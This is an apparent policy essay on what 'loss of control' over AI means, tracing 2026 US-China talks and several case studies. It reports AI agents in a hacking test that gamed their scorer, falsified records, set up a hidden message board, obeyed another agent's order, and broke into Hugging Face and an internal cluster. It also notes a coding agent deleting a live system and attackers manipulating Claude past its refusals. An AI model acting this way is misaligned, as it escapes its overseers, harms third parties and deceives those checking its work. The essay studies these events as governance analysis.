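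A person intended the harm, the system acted within its operators' instructions, and the operators could have stopped it. Anthropic, the developer, also disrupted the campaign. The system did break Anthropic's rules, because the attackers had manipulated it into helping. The company's safeguards failed, as safeguards do whenever somebody gets past a chatbot's refusals.

The campaign doesn't fit the second meaning either, because the weapons entry in Framework 2.0 leaves out cyberattacks. As reported, the campaign was only misuse. If the spies had used Claude to steal a chemical weapon design from one of their targets, weapons knowledge would have spread through AI, though by theft rather than from a model's training data.

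### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face without being told to. The test measured how well several of OpenAI's models could hack. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it uses such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks that use real software flaws, and in each one an agent has to exploit a piece of software to obtain a hidden code. OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards and intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

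Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and agents stuck on these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They found a way to leave one another messages and, on July 8, set up a shared message board. OpenAI reports that 93% of the tasks they discussed there during the incident were among those 198.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the board by July 13, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt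 (2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents' motive was quite narrow. Within hours they had found a way to produce the hidden codes without solving the tasks, but they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got them. They broke into Hugging Face hoping to find records from other runs of the test that would show how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues think this mattered more to the agents than stealing answers, which was OpenAI's first explanation for the attack. In fact, OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the agents got the codes, so the break-in could not have improved their results.

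Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion. The company reported it to law enforcement and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Wijk and colleagues found that the attack had weakened by the morning of July 12, because many of the agents' runs had ended and the intrusion had produced little that helped them cheat. Other agents turned back to OpenAI's network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. On July 19 a security alert led OpenAI to investigate and start shutting the test down. OpenAI connected the test to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day, and later quarantined the weights of the main model involved.

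The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but they focused on the week from July 7 to July 13 and did not assess OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI is the main source for the warning signs before that week and the events after it.

Nobody seems to have intended the harm. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. In KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute said that if a foreign state had carried out the same intrusion on purpose, people would probably call it "a dangerous act of cyber-espionage". Much of what the agents did, both here and in the campaign that Anthropic reported, would fit either an unintended intrusion or deliberate espionage, and the difference lies in what people had ordered.

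The agents clearly acted outside their instructions, because OpenAI had told them to hack only the software in the test. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents realised the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined anyway. A few refused, and OpenAI quotes one that called the attack "clearly unethical", so ChinaTalk is wrong to say that none of them considered it unethical. Another agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until a fellow agent posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. It took this order as authorisation, although the agent that posted it had no authority to give it.

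It is harder to say whether OpenAI could still have stopped the agents. Its staff had a way to do so all along, but most of them didn't know that they needed it. OpenAI stopped the agents once it understood what was happening, 11 days after the message board appeared. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed, or failed to act on, several earlier signs. In late May, one internal team had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

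Under the strictest definitions, this incident was not a loss of control, because there was a clear path to regaining control. It does fit the broad reading of the EU Code and the definition in the American glossary published by Brookings, which covers people being unable to "direct or oversee" a system. "A temporary loss of control over AI" seems a fair description. The second meaning doesn't apply, since nobody gained any knowledge of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons or missiles. OpenAI was measuring an ability that criminals might misuse, but no criminal was involved when the test went wrong.

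### What officials and the press called it

OpenAI first described the attack as an "unprecedented cyber incident". In August the company called it a "warning shot" that today's models present "the possibility of loss-of-control incidents", and wrote of models reaching a level that could allow for "real loss of control". That wording suggests that OpenAI doesn't consider the July attack a real loss of control.

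Others were less cautious. TIME ran a headline stating that OpenAI had lost control of a model, and Booth reports that observers saw the incident as the first real example of what researchers had long feared. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Booth it was a wake-up call about both loss of control and security at AI companies. The British government responded to both problems. Its AI Security Institute began studying how the agents had behaved, while a spokesperson urged organisations to improve their cyber defences.

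Senators from both parties demanded information from OpenAI. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) connects their questions with fears of AI programs "eluding human control". Senator Hawley, whose bill has the broadest definition of loss of control, put more of the blame on people, calling the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). These descriptions are compatible, since reckless decisions are one way to lose control of an AI system.

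Chinese coverage also used "loss of control" to mean losing control over AI systems. ChinaTalk reports that state-led channels on the social network Weibo promoted the hashtag "OpenAI lost control of its model". A newspaper published by the science ministry pointed out that no human had directly instructed the agents to attack Hugging Face.

Some critics thought the label misleading. Common Dreams reports that Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the terms "rogue" and "loss of human control". She thought people were confusing autonomy with a faulty reward function, the rule that scores a system's behaviour in training. Klonick (2026) argues that the real lesson is how self-serving hype steers regulators toward the wrong fixes.

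Khlaaf has a good point about the cause. OpenAI found that one of the training runs behind the main model had reinforced increasingly complex cheating. But under the common definitions, loss of control depends on whether people can direct or stop a system, regardless of why they can't, and a faulty reward function is a well-known source of misalignment. Her objection is more useful as a guide to prevention. She told Booth that the test environment was never truly sealed, because the agents could connect to a service for downloading software. Nuclear plants often physically disconnect their most sensitive systems from the internet.

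California's law on frontier AI did not require OpenAI to report the attack, according to KQED. The law's item on loss of control covers only incidents that cause death or injury, and this one caused neither. A single injury would have been enough to require a report, though Booth mentions only the law's much higher threshold for catastrophic risk.

KQED adds that the law excludes the kind of safety test that OpenAI was running. This is less certain, because the exclusion is in the item on deception, and ExploitGym was designed to make models hack, not deceive. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained falsified output. The deception was aimed at the automatic scorer rather than any human. A lawyer could still argue that deceiving a developer's scorer is deceiving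 the developer, but would also have to show that this revealed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

### A crisis that governments can't control

A military crisis can get out of control even if every weapon operates as ordered. This is one reason the Brookings glossary defines an "out of control AI-powered military crisis" separately from loss of control. Such a crisis can start with a "technological chain reaction" that governments can't halt quickly, or at all. A technical failure might cause this, but so might the weapon's "design specifications", so a weapon could set off the crisis by working as its makers planned.

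In the glossary's other version, governments are unsure which of their own actions will escalate the conflict, or whether the other side is escalating deliberately. This uncertainty can follow accidental, unauthorised or intentional use of an AI-powered weapon.

Suppose two navies have drones that automatically return fire. Each navy can switch off its own drones, but neither wants to go first while the other's are still flying. Both governments still control their AI systems, but they have lost control of the fighting because it depends partly on the other side's decisions. A better off switch wouldn't restore that control, and they would probably have to talk to each other to regain it.

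This third kind of loss can also result from a loss of control over AI. In Stix and colleagues' war scenario, an AI system misinterprets Chinese manoeuvres and launches drones that jam signals. China responds, both sides mobilise AI-directed systems, and neighbouring countries deploy autonomous defences with little oversight. Diplomacy fails and "control slips from human hands", which could refer to the weapons, the crisis or both. If commanders had never authorised the first launch, they had lost control of an AI system by then, but if they had told it to respond automatically to threats, it made a terrible mistake within its instructions. Neither version involves control over weapons knowledge, because the states already have the weapons.

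| Case | Did a person intend the harm? | Did the system act outside its instructions? | Could those responsible still stop it? | Which meaning fits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Probably, the thief | No, it obeys the thief | The thief could, the developer couldn't | Weapons knowledge, if the model gives real uplift |
| Openly released weights | Not the developer, though a user might | No | Users could stop their own copies, the developer couldn't | Weapons knowledge, on the same condition |
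| Agent launched to escape everyone | Yes | Not at first, but it ignores later orders | No | AI, or both if it also spreads weapons knowledge |
| Pandemic: AI system recruits terrorists | Yes, the terrorists | Yes | No | Both |
| Pandemic: AI system acts alone | No | Yes | No | AI |
| Pandemic: terrorist uses an obedient chatbot | Yes | No | The chatbot yes, the outbreak no | Weapons knowledge |
| Espionage campaign of 2025 | Yes | No, though it broke Anthropic's rules | Yes | Neither |
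| Attack on Hugging Face | No | Yes | Yes, once OpenAI noticed | AI, temporarily |
| Military crisis | Sometimes | Not necessarily | Perhaps the weapons, but not the crisis | Neither, unless an AI system also escapes control |

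## What did the United States and China mean by loss of control in their 2026 talks?

The United States and China seem to have differed in their priorities rather than in what they meant by "loss of control". This judgement is tentative because they negotiated in private and published little about what they discussed. In their main public statements on AI in 2026, neither country's leaders used the phrase to mean the spread of weapons knowledge. China's president, Xi Jinping, used *shikong* (loss of control) once in a July speech, apparently about AI itself. China's account of his September talks with US President Donald Trump mentions human control and misuse as separate concerns. American officials spoke first about keeping powerful models away from dangerous groups, and later about keeping people in charge of the technology.

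### A dialogue agreed in May

Trump visited Xi in Beijing in May 2026. Neither government's account of the meeting explicitly mentioned their competition over technology, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Washington research institute CSIS. Trump confirmed aboard Air Force One that AI guardrails were on the agenda. The Next Web described this as more a "procedural signal" than a policy announcement.

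On May 19, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI. In his remarks, as given in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), he spoke of developing and governing AI well but named no particular danger. The South China Morning Post (2026) reported that the rapid spread of AI had increased both countries' concerns about "potential misuse". This evidence is thin, but it suggests that the talks began with concern about people misusing AI.

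Xiao Qian of Tsinghua CISS noted in *Foreign Policy* that the two governments had not held an official dialogue on AI since May 2024, when Joe Biden was president. Their officials therefore had little recent experience with each other's terms.

### Xi's speech in Shanghai

On July 17 Xi gave the opening speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. One of his four main points was safety. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "prevent abuses and malicious use, and ensure that AI is always under human control", according to the official English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

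That sentence doesn't make clear how preventing misuse relates to human control. They could be separate goals, or preventing misuse could be part of keeping AI under human control. This broader reading would bring Xi closer to the weapons entry in Framework 2.0, but little else in the speech supports it.

*Shikong* ("loss of control") occurs only once, near the end of Xi's speech. In the Chinese text printed by the People's Daily, he says that the faster AI technology advances, the more promptly people must improve "measures to prevent *shikong*" (防范失控的措施). He doesn't say what might go out of control, but he most likely meant AI, since the sentence is about AI technology. Earlier in the speech, he compares AI to a *qianlima*, a legendary horse that can run about 500 kilometres in a day, and wants it to run steadily as well as fast, which suggests a worry that it might bolt.

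Specialists disagreed about how significant this was. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of short commentaries on the conference, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes that *shikong* most probably refers to the risk of AI systems misbehaving. She notes that Xi warned in January about future technologies in general, but she knows of no earlier time he spoke of loss of control over AI specifically.

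Arcesati is less sure that China's leaders share the international safety community's concern with misalignment. Xi's reference to "inherent and secondary risks" is one hint that they might, since inherent risks could include flaws in a model's design. The phrase also matches two of the three classes in TC260's framework. But a day before the speech, the Communist Party's leading theory journal published an essay that Arcesati thinks points to a wider idea of human control, which includes preserving people's judgement and power as they come to rely on AI. Losing these would be close to what Bengio and colleagues call "passive" loss of control, which doesn't require an AI system to disobey people.

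Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group puts more weight on Xi's audience. When Chinese models lagged behind, she writes, decision makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem. Now that these models are near the frontier, China has a reason to show other countries that it shares their concerns, particularly those it wants to adopt its technology. Lu leaves open whether the change is "strategic or opportunistic". Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, another consultancy, focuses on regulation and expects more testing of models before release and stricter rules about what Chinese companies can release.

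These readings don't necessarily conflict, because a leader can have a real worry and also find it useful to express. None of the contributors connects *shikong* in the speech with weapons knowledge. In Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Paul Triolo recalls a leading AI safety researcher at the conference joking that Xi's comments on safety "could have been written by me".

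The conference also issued a chair's statement with 15 points, which the People's Daily printed on the same page as the speech. Point seven repeats Xi's words about preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control. Point nine calls for clear limits on what AI agents may decide and do, and for ways to trace their behaviour. Point ten urges countries to work together to stop terrorists, extremists and international criminal gangs from misusing AI.

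In Framework 2.0, TC260 wrote about extremists and terrorists under a title containing *shikong*. Ten months later, in a statement for an international audience, the Chinese hosts covered much the same people in a separate point, point ten, under "abuse and malicious use" (滥用恶用). The statement doesn't mention nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, so it isn't a revision of the weapons entry. But it shows that Chinese officials can discuss the danger from terrorists without calling it a loss of control.

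### What "controllable" means

Xi also used an older official term, *kekong* (可控, "controllable"), which shares the character *kong* with *shikong*. The heading of his point on safety includes the phrase *anquan kekong* (安全可控), which the foreign ministry translates as "secure and controllable".

Chinese AI policy has used *kekong* for years, and Arcesati warns that the meaning of "control" in it can vary widely, from political control to cybersecurity to a preference for domestic technology. A chatbot that never criticises the Communist Party is controllable in the political sense. A power company's AI system is controllable in the cybersecurity sense if hackers can't take it over. The preference for domestic technology reflects a concern about dependence on foreign suppliers. A Chinese bank that runs its software on Chinese chips, for example, doesn't have to worry that Washington will cut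 off its supplies. Zhou Hongyi meant something similar when he said that companies in sensitive fields need models they can "control independently".

All these uses differ from loss of control over AI because the threat comes from critics, hackers or a foreign government rather than from the system's own behaviour. These concerns can also conflict. An American open-weight model running on a Chinese company's own computers might follow instructions very reliably, but officials could still object to its politics or origin.

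The Shanghai chair's statement also applies the word "controllable" to data, which it says should be "manageable, controllable and traceable" (可管、可控、可追溯). That passage is about privacy, property rights and the flow of data, not weapons. But it shows that Chinese policy can describe information, as well as machines, as controllable or uncontrollable, so it is less surprising that TC260 wrote of weapons knowledge getting out of control.

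The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) is another possible source of confusion, because it means both "safety" and "security". During the Shanghai conference, people close to China's regulators told Alvin Graylin, of the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, that in practice regulators understand safety as security and control over information. A Chinese official who calls for safe and controllable AI may be thinking largely of censorship, while an American counterpart may think of a reliable off switch.

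"Human control" is more precise than *kekong* because it specifies that humans should have control, but not which ones. A government that can order a company to change its model's answers has a kind of human control that most American writers on AI safety don't have in mind.

### What each side wanted to discuss

In late August 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent previewed the American agenda for the talks at a G20 finance meeting in North Carolina. The agenda reportedly included guardrails to keep powerful AI models "from falling into the hands of non-state actors", a term that covers terrorists and criminal gangs. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) suggests that this could be an indirect way to approach loss of control over AI.

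Taken at face value, though, Bessent's remarks were about proliferation. He was worried about who would have the models, and a model that obeys a terrorist perfectly is more dangerous than one that doesn't. His concern is much closer to the weapons entry in Framework 2.0, except that he spoke of models spreading and TC260 wrote of knowledge spreading. If an American negotiator had raised this agenda item and a Chinese negotiator had replied with the weapons entry, the two would have been discussing nearly the same thing, although only the Chinese side would have called it *shikong*.

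The Center for American Progress also cites a Reuters report that Washington wanted to cooperate on monitoring "AI-directed cyberattacks". That phrase could cover an attack that an AI system starts by itself, as with Hugging Face, or one in which spies give the system its targets, as in the campaign that Anthropic disclosed. American officials raised the idea of asking AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks.

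The state broadcaster CCTV indicated some of China's terms in a post. It called for distinguishing a "genuine security threat" from what is "merely technological competition". It also demanded that the United States first show that any rules would bind American companies, and singled out Anthropic. Both conditions apply under either meaning of "loss of control". They reflect a suspicion that Washington would use safety as a reason to hold back Chinese companies. Xi had made the same complaint in Shanghai when he opposed stretching the concept of national security.

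Each side may have found it easier to stress the danger it could blame on the other, which would help explain why the Chinese side talked more about human control and the American side more about who gets powerful models. The Center for American Progress thinks Beijing probably expects an uncontrollable model to come from an American laboratory under pressure from competitors and investors. The best-known rogue agents of 2026 were American. Bessent later called for American companies to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

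### The September summit

Trump and Xi met again at the White House on September 24. Xi said publicly that the two countries had a responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control", as reported in The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Hours earlier, Trump had written on social media that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice.

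China's foreign ministry published its account of the private talks the next day. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) quotes Xi's proposal that the two sides "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". The next sentence is "AI must be kept under human control". This is the clearest Chinese statement from the talks, and it refers to misuse and loss of human control in separate sentences and different terms.

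According to the account, Trump also said that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should cooperate more on it. His post that morning had quite a different tone. The White House had not yet published its own account, so this version of his remarks came from the Chinese side alone.

The governments then announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets their two almost identical texts side by side. Both promise to discuss "risks and benefits", but the White House uses the term "Super Intelligence (SI)" where China's State Council uses "AI". The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026" and the State Council "in November 2026". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, also reports the White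 House's term and deadline.

"Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI in general. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people, so a specialist might think an "SI incident" had to involve something extraordinary. The Chinese text rules out that reading. Officials evidently knew they were using different names for the same thing, and they still agreed on a text.

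Neither of the quoted texts defines "incident", and their wording fits both meanings of "loss of control". An AI agent that broke into a foreign company's systems without orders would presumably qualify. It is less certain that either government would use the channel to report a terrorist who had obtained weapons instructions from a chatbot that did what he asked.

### Shenzhen in November

Bessent came closer to the usual meaning of "loss of control" in a speech in New York on November 10. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Tests before release can be used to detect weapons knowledge or disobedience. The quoted words concern control over AI and resemble what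 Xi had been saying since July.

The presidents met in Shenzhen on November 19, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi asked Trump to join him in guarding against AI's security risks and keeping the technology "under human control", according to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

On the same day, Trump told the other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". Xi was talking about people staying in charge of AI, but the longer quotation in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) makes it clear enough that Trump was objecting to governments restricting an industry. He had just warned that the technology had "some bad elements" that people must manage carefully, so he wasn't asking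 for AI systems that nobody could control. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that he had also told Fox News that both he and Xi wanted regulations, though he may have meant national rules rather than global ones.

Bessent described the most concrete result in two ways on the business channel CNBC the next day. In one version, the two presidents want people to take part in "any military decisions that SI makes". The other version is weaker: "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Two navies whose drones automatically return fire would break the stronger rule, but might comply with the weaker one if a person had ordered the original patrol.

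Both versions of the rule are about human control over AI, specifically how much authority commanders give to a machine. Either version could forbid a drone that fires exactly when ordered to, even though such a drone has not escaped anyone's control. The agreement, as Bessent described it, would not limit the spread of weapons knowledge.

It is unclear from reports of the summit whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue in November. Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. On the day of the meeting, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* ("Xi Jinping's request to the US") reported that the governments still had to settle the details of the incident channel. In its account, China promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. The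 presidents expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

| Date in 2026 | Statement | Which danger do the words support? |
|---|---|---|
| July 17 | Xi calls for measures to prevent *shikong* and for AI "always under human control" | Loss of control over AI, most naturally |
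| July 17 | The Shanghai chair's statement urges countries to stop terrorists from misusing AI | Misuse, which could include weapons |
| Late August | Bessent wants to keep powerful models from "non-state actors" | Proliferation |
| September 24 | Xi proposes preventing "misuse and abuse" and keeping AI under human control | Both, under separate names |
| September 25–26 | The governments announce a channel for "SI" or "AI" incidents | Either |
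| November 10 | Bessent wants "human judgment firmly in command" | Loss of control over AI |
| November 19 | Xi asks that AI remain "under human control" | Loss of control over AI |
| November 20 | Bessent reports an agreement on humans in military decisions | Human authority over AI in war |

### What Chinese experts and developers care about

Official statements don't show how seriously people in China take either danger. On a visit to Shanghai, Graylin found that leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as compliance with government rules. Loss of control over AI is largely absent from their priorities, he found, although some safety institutes pay more attention to it. Regulators mainly worry about whether AI-generated content follows state rules. Graylin's contacts also paid comparatively little attention to the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or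 explosive weapons.

Several of the people Graylin met argued that American chip restrictions make this worse, because a company short of computing power has less to spare for testing. Companies that want more chips benefit from this argument, but it could still be true. Graylin also noticed that Chinese developers use "artificial general intelligence" to mean a system "smart enough to do human work", not a conscious or godlike one, and he thinks this difference may lead them and some people in the American debate to misunderstand each other. TC260's entry on self-aware AI competing with humanity is evidently more dramatic than the way many Chinese engineers talk.

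Xiao is more hopeful. Shortly before the September summit, she wrote that the two countries had begun to agree at least on the importance of AI safety. As evidence, she cites Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai, who had both spoken publicly about artificial general intelligence and stressed safety evaluation and responsible deployment. She thinks dialogue can't end the strategic competition but can help the two countries manage shared risks and keep that competition from causing a crisis.

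Xiao cites company leaders' public statements, where it is easy to sound responsible, while Graylin reports private conversations, which are harder for others to check. Graylin's account is probably the better guide to how Chinese companies currently spend their money, but Xiao's suggests where their leaders think the debate is heading. Neither treats weapons knowledge and uncontrollable AI as a single problem.

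The Center for American Progress cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab as saying that people in China define "loss of control" in many different ways. This fits the differences between Xi's speech, TC260's weapons entry and Li Qiang's glossary. An American negotiator therefore can't safely assume that other Chinese officials share one official's definition.

### Three recommendations for the talks

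Before the September summit, American analysts gave nearly opposite advice on what the talks should cover. The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, wanted them to centre on loss of control over AI. It proposed that American officials begin with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack and take questions from Chinese officials. It then wanted them to ask directly whether China would consider ways to "pace the frontier", meaning to moderate how fast companies develop the most advanced AI.

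The think tank listed five goals: an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns, a shared definition of a "genuine security threat", a working group with a date for its next meeting, a commitment to publish research on alignment and control, and a joint statement by the two presidents. Each government would have its own reasons to fear an uncontrollable model, so the think tank's case doesn't depend on trust. The Communist Party, for example, would not want a rogue AI system to cause nationwide chaos that threatened its rule.

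Graylin expected proposals about uncontrollable AI to make little progress because Chinese regulators were focused on other things. He thought the two countries would do better to cooperate against malicious users of AI in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry. But by his own account, regulators were not focused on catastrophic misuse either, so their priorities alone can't explain why one proposal would succeed and the other fail. A better explanation may be that terrorists are a common enemy, and a government can agree to fight them without admitting that its own companies might lose control of what they build.

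MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, proposed a third option. The two countries would have a modest exchange of technical practices on cybersecurity, weapons-related misuse and reliability failures, without negotiating an agreement or discussing export controls. The list includes both weapons and malfunctioning systems, in plain terms that don't require either side to accept a particular theory of how AI might escape control.

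Events since then have partly supported each of these views. The incident channel resembles the red phone, and the governments set a date for another exchange. But they published no definition of a genuine security threat, and in September they issued parallel texts instead of a joint presidential statement about loss of control. Graylin seems to have underestimated how readily Xi would talk about human control, though he could fairly reply that Xi offered a slogan and made no proposal. The Chinese account of the summit called for joint action against misuse, but the published texts don't describe a specific operation or programme.

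Officials in Washington also resisted slowing AI development. Trump wanted to leave AI as it was, and on September 8 Bessent had said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Bessent understood the purpose of a pause but rejected it because he expected China to carry on. A clearer definition of "loss of control" would not have changed that expectation.

American writers can also confuse the two dangers, even when no translation is involved. At one point, the Center for American Progress lists "individuals with increased ability to create chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear weapons" among the possible results of losing control of AI. This makes sense if an escaped model helps those individuals, as in one of the pandemic scenarios that Stix and colleagues reviewed, but not if they get help from a chatbot that remains under control.

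### Did the two sides misunderstand each other?

Nothing in the public statements suggests that American and Chinese officials misunderstood each other about "loss of control". Such a misunderstanding would be recognisable. American officials might, for instance, propose a system for shutting down rogue agents, and Chinese officials might accept it, believing they had agreed to keep weapons material out of training data. When Chinese leaders raised the danger from malicious users, they generally called it "misuse", and when Bessent raised it, he specified who should not have the models.

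The disagreements that became public were about interests and priorities, so shared definitions would not resolve them. The United States wanted to keep its lead and restrict China's access to chips, while China wanted fewer export controls and rules that bound American companies first. Both governments accepted that people should control AI, but they disagreed about whether new international rules were a good way to achieve it.

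The public record can't rule out a private misunderstanding. Diplomats often choose general terms like "human control" because each side can accept them for its own reasons. If the two governments do mean different things by a shared phrase, the difference more likely comes from *kekong* than from *shikong*, because officials use *kekong* more often and for more purposes. The word "incident" may cause problems sooner, because whoever answers the new channel will have to decide which events to report.

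## Does the ambiguity do harm, and what would remove it?

The ambiguity of "loss of control" probably does some harm, but nobody seems to have measured how much. The best evidence, which comes from research on other agreements, suggests that loose wording does less damage in a declaration than in a binding rule. The simplest and most useful remedy is to state who might lose control of what.

### Four ways it could do harm

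The term "loss of control" doesn't specify how serious an event has to be, or whether people have lost control of an AI system or of weapons knowledge. If the threshold for seriousness is unclear, people could raise false alarms or overlook real warnings. Negotiators who mean different kinds of control could think they agree when they don't, and people could mistake a safeguard against one risk for a safeguard against the other.

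Stix and colleagues warn that people may end up "crying wolf" about events that fall short of a loss of control, and that others may then dismiss the danger as remote and speculative. The term is certainly used broadly. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) studied how outsiders could detect AI systems operating beyond human control. They report that the Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, has documented hundreds of real-world incidents, but that nobody had confirmed a real loss of control by June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The observatory collects deceptive or disobedient behaviour from conversations that users have shared, which may only be an early sign of something worse. Someone who knew only the project's name and its count could easily think that people had lost control of AI systems hundreds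 of times.

None of this shows that the warning has lost force. To show that, researchers would have to find that people who had heard several false alarms took the next one less seriously. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that people confronted with apocalyptic warnings about AI stayed aware of its present harms, according to a University of Zurich announcement by Huber. Such warnings need not distract people from other harms, but people might still tire of warnings that prove false.

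The argument about missed warnings is that people can lose control gradually, with no identifiable moment of loss. Specialists already disagree about which small failures matter. In December 2025 a coding agent at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, was given a routine bug to fix and decided to delete and rebuild the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Bollinger and colleagues consider this the kind of event through which a loss of control could emerge. Stix and colleagues would probably not call it a loss of control, though they accept that small failures may be "canaries in the coal mine".

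Unclear wording wasn't obviously to blame for the warnings that people missed in 2026. OpenAI overlooked several signs before the attack on Hugging Face, and the reported failures were in monitoring and follow-up. California's law did not require a report of that attack because nobody had been hurt. That condition is clear, so even a precise definition can keep officials from receiving a warning. A narrower definition would reduce false alarms but exclude more early signs.

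The public record of the talks between the United States and China contains no clear case of false agreement, but other negotiations show what one might look like. The UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441 on Iraq's weapons in November 2002, and *Agreeing to Disagree* (Byers, 2004) recalls that observers at first celebrated the Council's new unity. Within months, Council members were arguing over whether the resolution allowed an invasion. But Byers describes the ambiguity as intentional, so it may have misled the public more than the diplomats. A difference in meaning that comes from translation could be worse, because nobody would expect the dispute.

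There is an argument for the fourth harm but no known case of it. Framework 2.0 puts end-use controls on AI in weapons settings under a heading about the risk of AI *shikong*. If a ministry turned that heading into a checklist, a company might satisfy it by screening its customers while doing nothing about AI agents that ignore orders. This seems less likely at companies like Meta and Google DeepMind, which assess the two risks separately.

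### What experiments on wording have found

No published experiment seems to have tested whether readers confuse the two meanings. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with a study of 815 people in the United States. Most of them read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems, which suggest what to watch or buy. Some read versions that described the software in human terms, for instance by mentioning how models "think", and others read the same material in neutral terms. Before and after reading, they answered questions on several subjects, including whether people might become unable to turn off advanced AI systems.

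The human terms made little or no difference to participants' views, but the views of the 97 who read articles about catastrophic risks instead changed substantially. People can evidently change their minds about AI in a single sitting, though in this experiment the message mattered much more than the style.

That result is only partly reassuring about "loss of control". Hou and colleagues changed how each text sounded but kept its substance the same. An ambiguous phrase can change what a reader thinks the text means, since one person may picture a runaway AI agent and another a terrorist using a chatbot. The participants were also members of the public, not officials who have to apply a rule.

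Other studies measure what motivates people rather than what they understand. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents and found that risks to jobs and children mobilised them most, while existential risk came last in every demographic group. Based on focus groups in July and August, Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends telling a story in stages. It puts an AI model that escapes and hacks others, as at Hugging Face, among the emerging problems, and catastrophes caused by humans later, among future ones. A campaigner can therefore present the two dangers separately and still have a story that works with both conservatives and liberals, though nobody has shown that it works because of the separation.

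Researchers could test this directly and cheaply by randomly showing officials different wordings of a reporting rule, describing an escaped agent and a chatbot that has helped a terrorist, and asking which of the two they would report. For FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), which used the same design, researchers asked 250 people nine questions about their understanding of AI, then randomly showed each of them one of five definitions. They paid each participant $2.50, or $625 in total.

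### The case for loose wording

Diplomats often choose vague words on purpose. Brookings' *When Ambiguity is Destructive* traces this technique, called constructive ambiguity, to Henry Kissinger in the 1970s. Its premise is that a text each side can read in its own way may serve the interests of both. But the practice is older. According to the Middle East Institute, the drafters of Security Council Resolution 242, adopted after the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, wrote it so that each side could read its own meaning into it.

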